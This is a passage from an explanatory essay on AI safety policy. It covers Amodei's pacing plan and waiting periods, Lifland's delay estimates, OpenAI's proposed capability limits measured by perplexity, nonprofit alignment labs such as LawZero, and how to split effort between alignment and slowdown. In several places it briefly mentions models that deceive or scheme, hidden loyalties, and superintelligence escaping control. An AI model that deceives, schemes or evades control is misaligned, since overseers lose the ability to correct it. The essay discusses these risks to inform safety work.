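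In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because models could not yet deceive or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from present models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

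Amodei's plan has three parts, which need not happen in order. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts the supporters' whole case, plus the critics' point that competition can make AI advance faster than safety research.

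In November Amodei also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. The delay would interrupt the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and it would give evaluators time to look for faults. Unlike the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, his proposals would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

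Lifland welcomes the waiting period but calculates that it would gain little time. All his estimates, except the one for delaying a single training run, assume that companies apply each rule throughout the period when AI is taking over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
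| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide ranges. The longest waiting period would give less than half of the extra year that Amodei called useful. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, because regulators would then not have to judge how dangerous each model was. He also doubts that the United States can slow down alone for the many years he thinks necessary, because its lead over China is much shorter than that.

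OpenAI suggested limits on how capable AI becomes, not only how fast it develops. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They would loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This concedes much to people who think alignment alone cannot make superintelligence safe.

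Any such limit needs a measure of capability. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Under a limit on capability, companies would agree not to build models with a perplexity below a set value.

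Perplexity measures only part of a model's capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity and still build more capable systems. Hubinger worries more about extensive reinforcement learning than about training models to predict text, so a limit on perplexity alone could shift effort toward the training he considers more dangerous.

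Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would mean or how to enforce it. Until someone does, he expects both sides to argue about benefits and dangers that no actual rule would produce. Pachocki's suggestion of perplexity as a measure is a start, because people can criticise a specific measure.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for profit makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the companies police themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, so a limit that froze the order of the companies would have protected its lead. Independent enforcement would answer much of this objection. It would also preserve more of the benefit of alignment research, because companies could not relax the limits after good news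 about safety.

### Moving the research out of the companies

Researchers who leave the companies could join LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. It aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect people's safety instructions. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, and Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more. LawZero has no shareholders, so it can hold back a system without disappointing investors.

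People who support doing alignment research in public or nonprofit laboratories accept that the research is necessary but think AI companies' incentives distort it. If they are right, these laboratories could study problems that don't affect sales and publish results that would embarrass a company. They might also find a safer way to design AI that the companies have little reason to look for.

An outside laboratory still needs permission to examine the most capable commercial models, and it may be years behind if it builds its own. Moving the research doesn't remove the racing objection, because companies could adopt a method that works and use the improvement to justify building more powerful systems. The power objection also remains, because government funding gives officials some influence over the research, and nonplus thought heads of government were more likely than company leaders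 to end up ruling through AI.

In a paper written for public funders, Guest and colleagues recommend supporting alignment work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. They also want funders to think systematically about how each project could backfire, and to favor work that reduces risk more than it increases AI's usefulness.

Suppose two projects would each make AI systems 10 per cent less dangerous. The first also makes them slightly more useful, so companies build 2 per cent more AI capability and total risk falls by about 8 per cent. The second makes them much more attractive to customers, so companies build 20 per cent more and total risk rises by 8 per cent. By this test of total risk, research on detecting hidden loyalties would usually be a better choice than training that makes a chatbot more pleasant. The test is hard to apply in advance, since researchers can't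 agree on the effects of RLHF even in hindsight. Funders can still use it to reject projects that companies would obviously pay for themselves.

### Dividing effort between alignment and a slowdown

Most of these options can be combined. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at the present pace, and companies will build superintelligence in four. Doubling the research effort cuts the work to five years, which is one year too long. Delaying superintelligence by a year gives researchers five years to do ten years of work. Doing both gives them just enough time. This assumes that twice the effort halves the time, which Lermen would dispute, but the example shows why someone who can't choose between alignment research and a slowdown may be right to support both.

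In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (November 2026), Seth Herd and cousin_it asked where people should put their money and effort. They had earlier failed to agree about whom powerful AI should obey. They used the same method this time, but convinced each other on many points and ended much closer to agreement.

Cousin_it reportedly argued for moving some money towards activism, on the grounds that Ralph Nader's campaigning helped make cars safer even though he never worked on car technology. Herd reportedly thought the answer depended on the project. They took seriously the possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding faults that would have frightened people into caution. But leaving the faults in place and hoping to fix them at the last minute would be a reckless way to get a warning.

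The two writers reportedly also reached a compromise on resignations, in which fewer than 5 per cent of the companies' alignment staff would leave in public protest, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. That would raise the alarm without leaving safety entirely to the optimists. Both writers wanted urgent work on alignment and on a slowdown. Herd's first priority was reportedly to find out whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman ones, which is now mostly guesswork.
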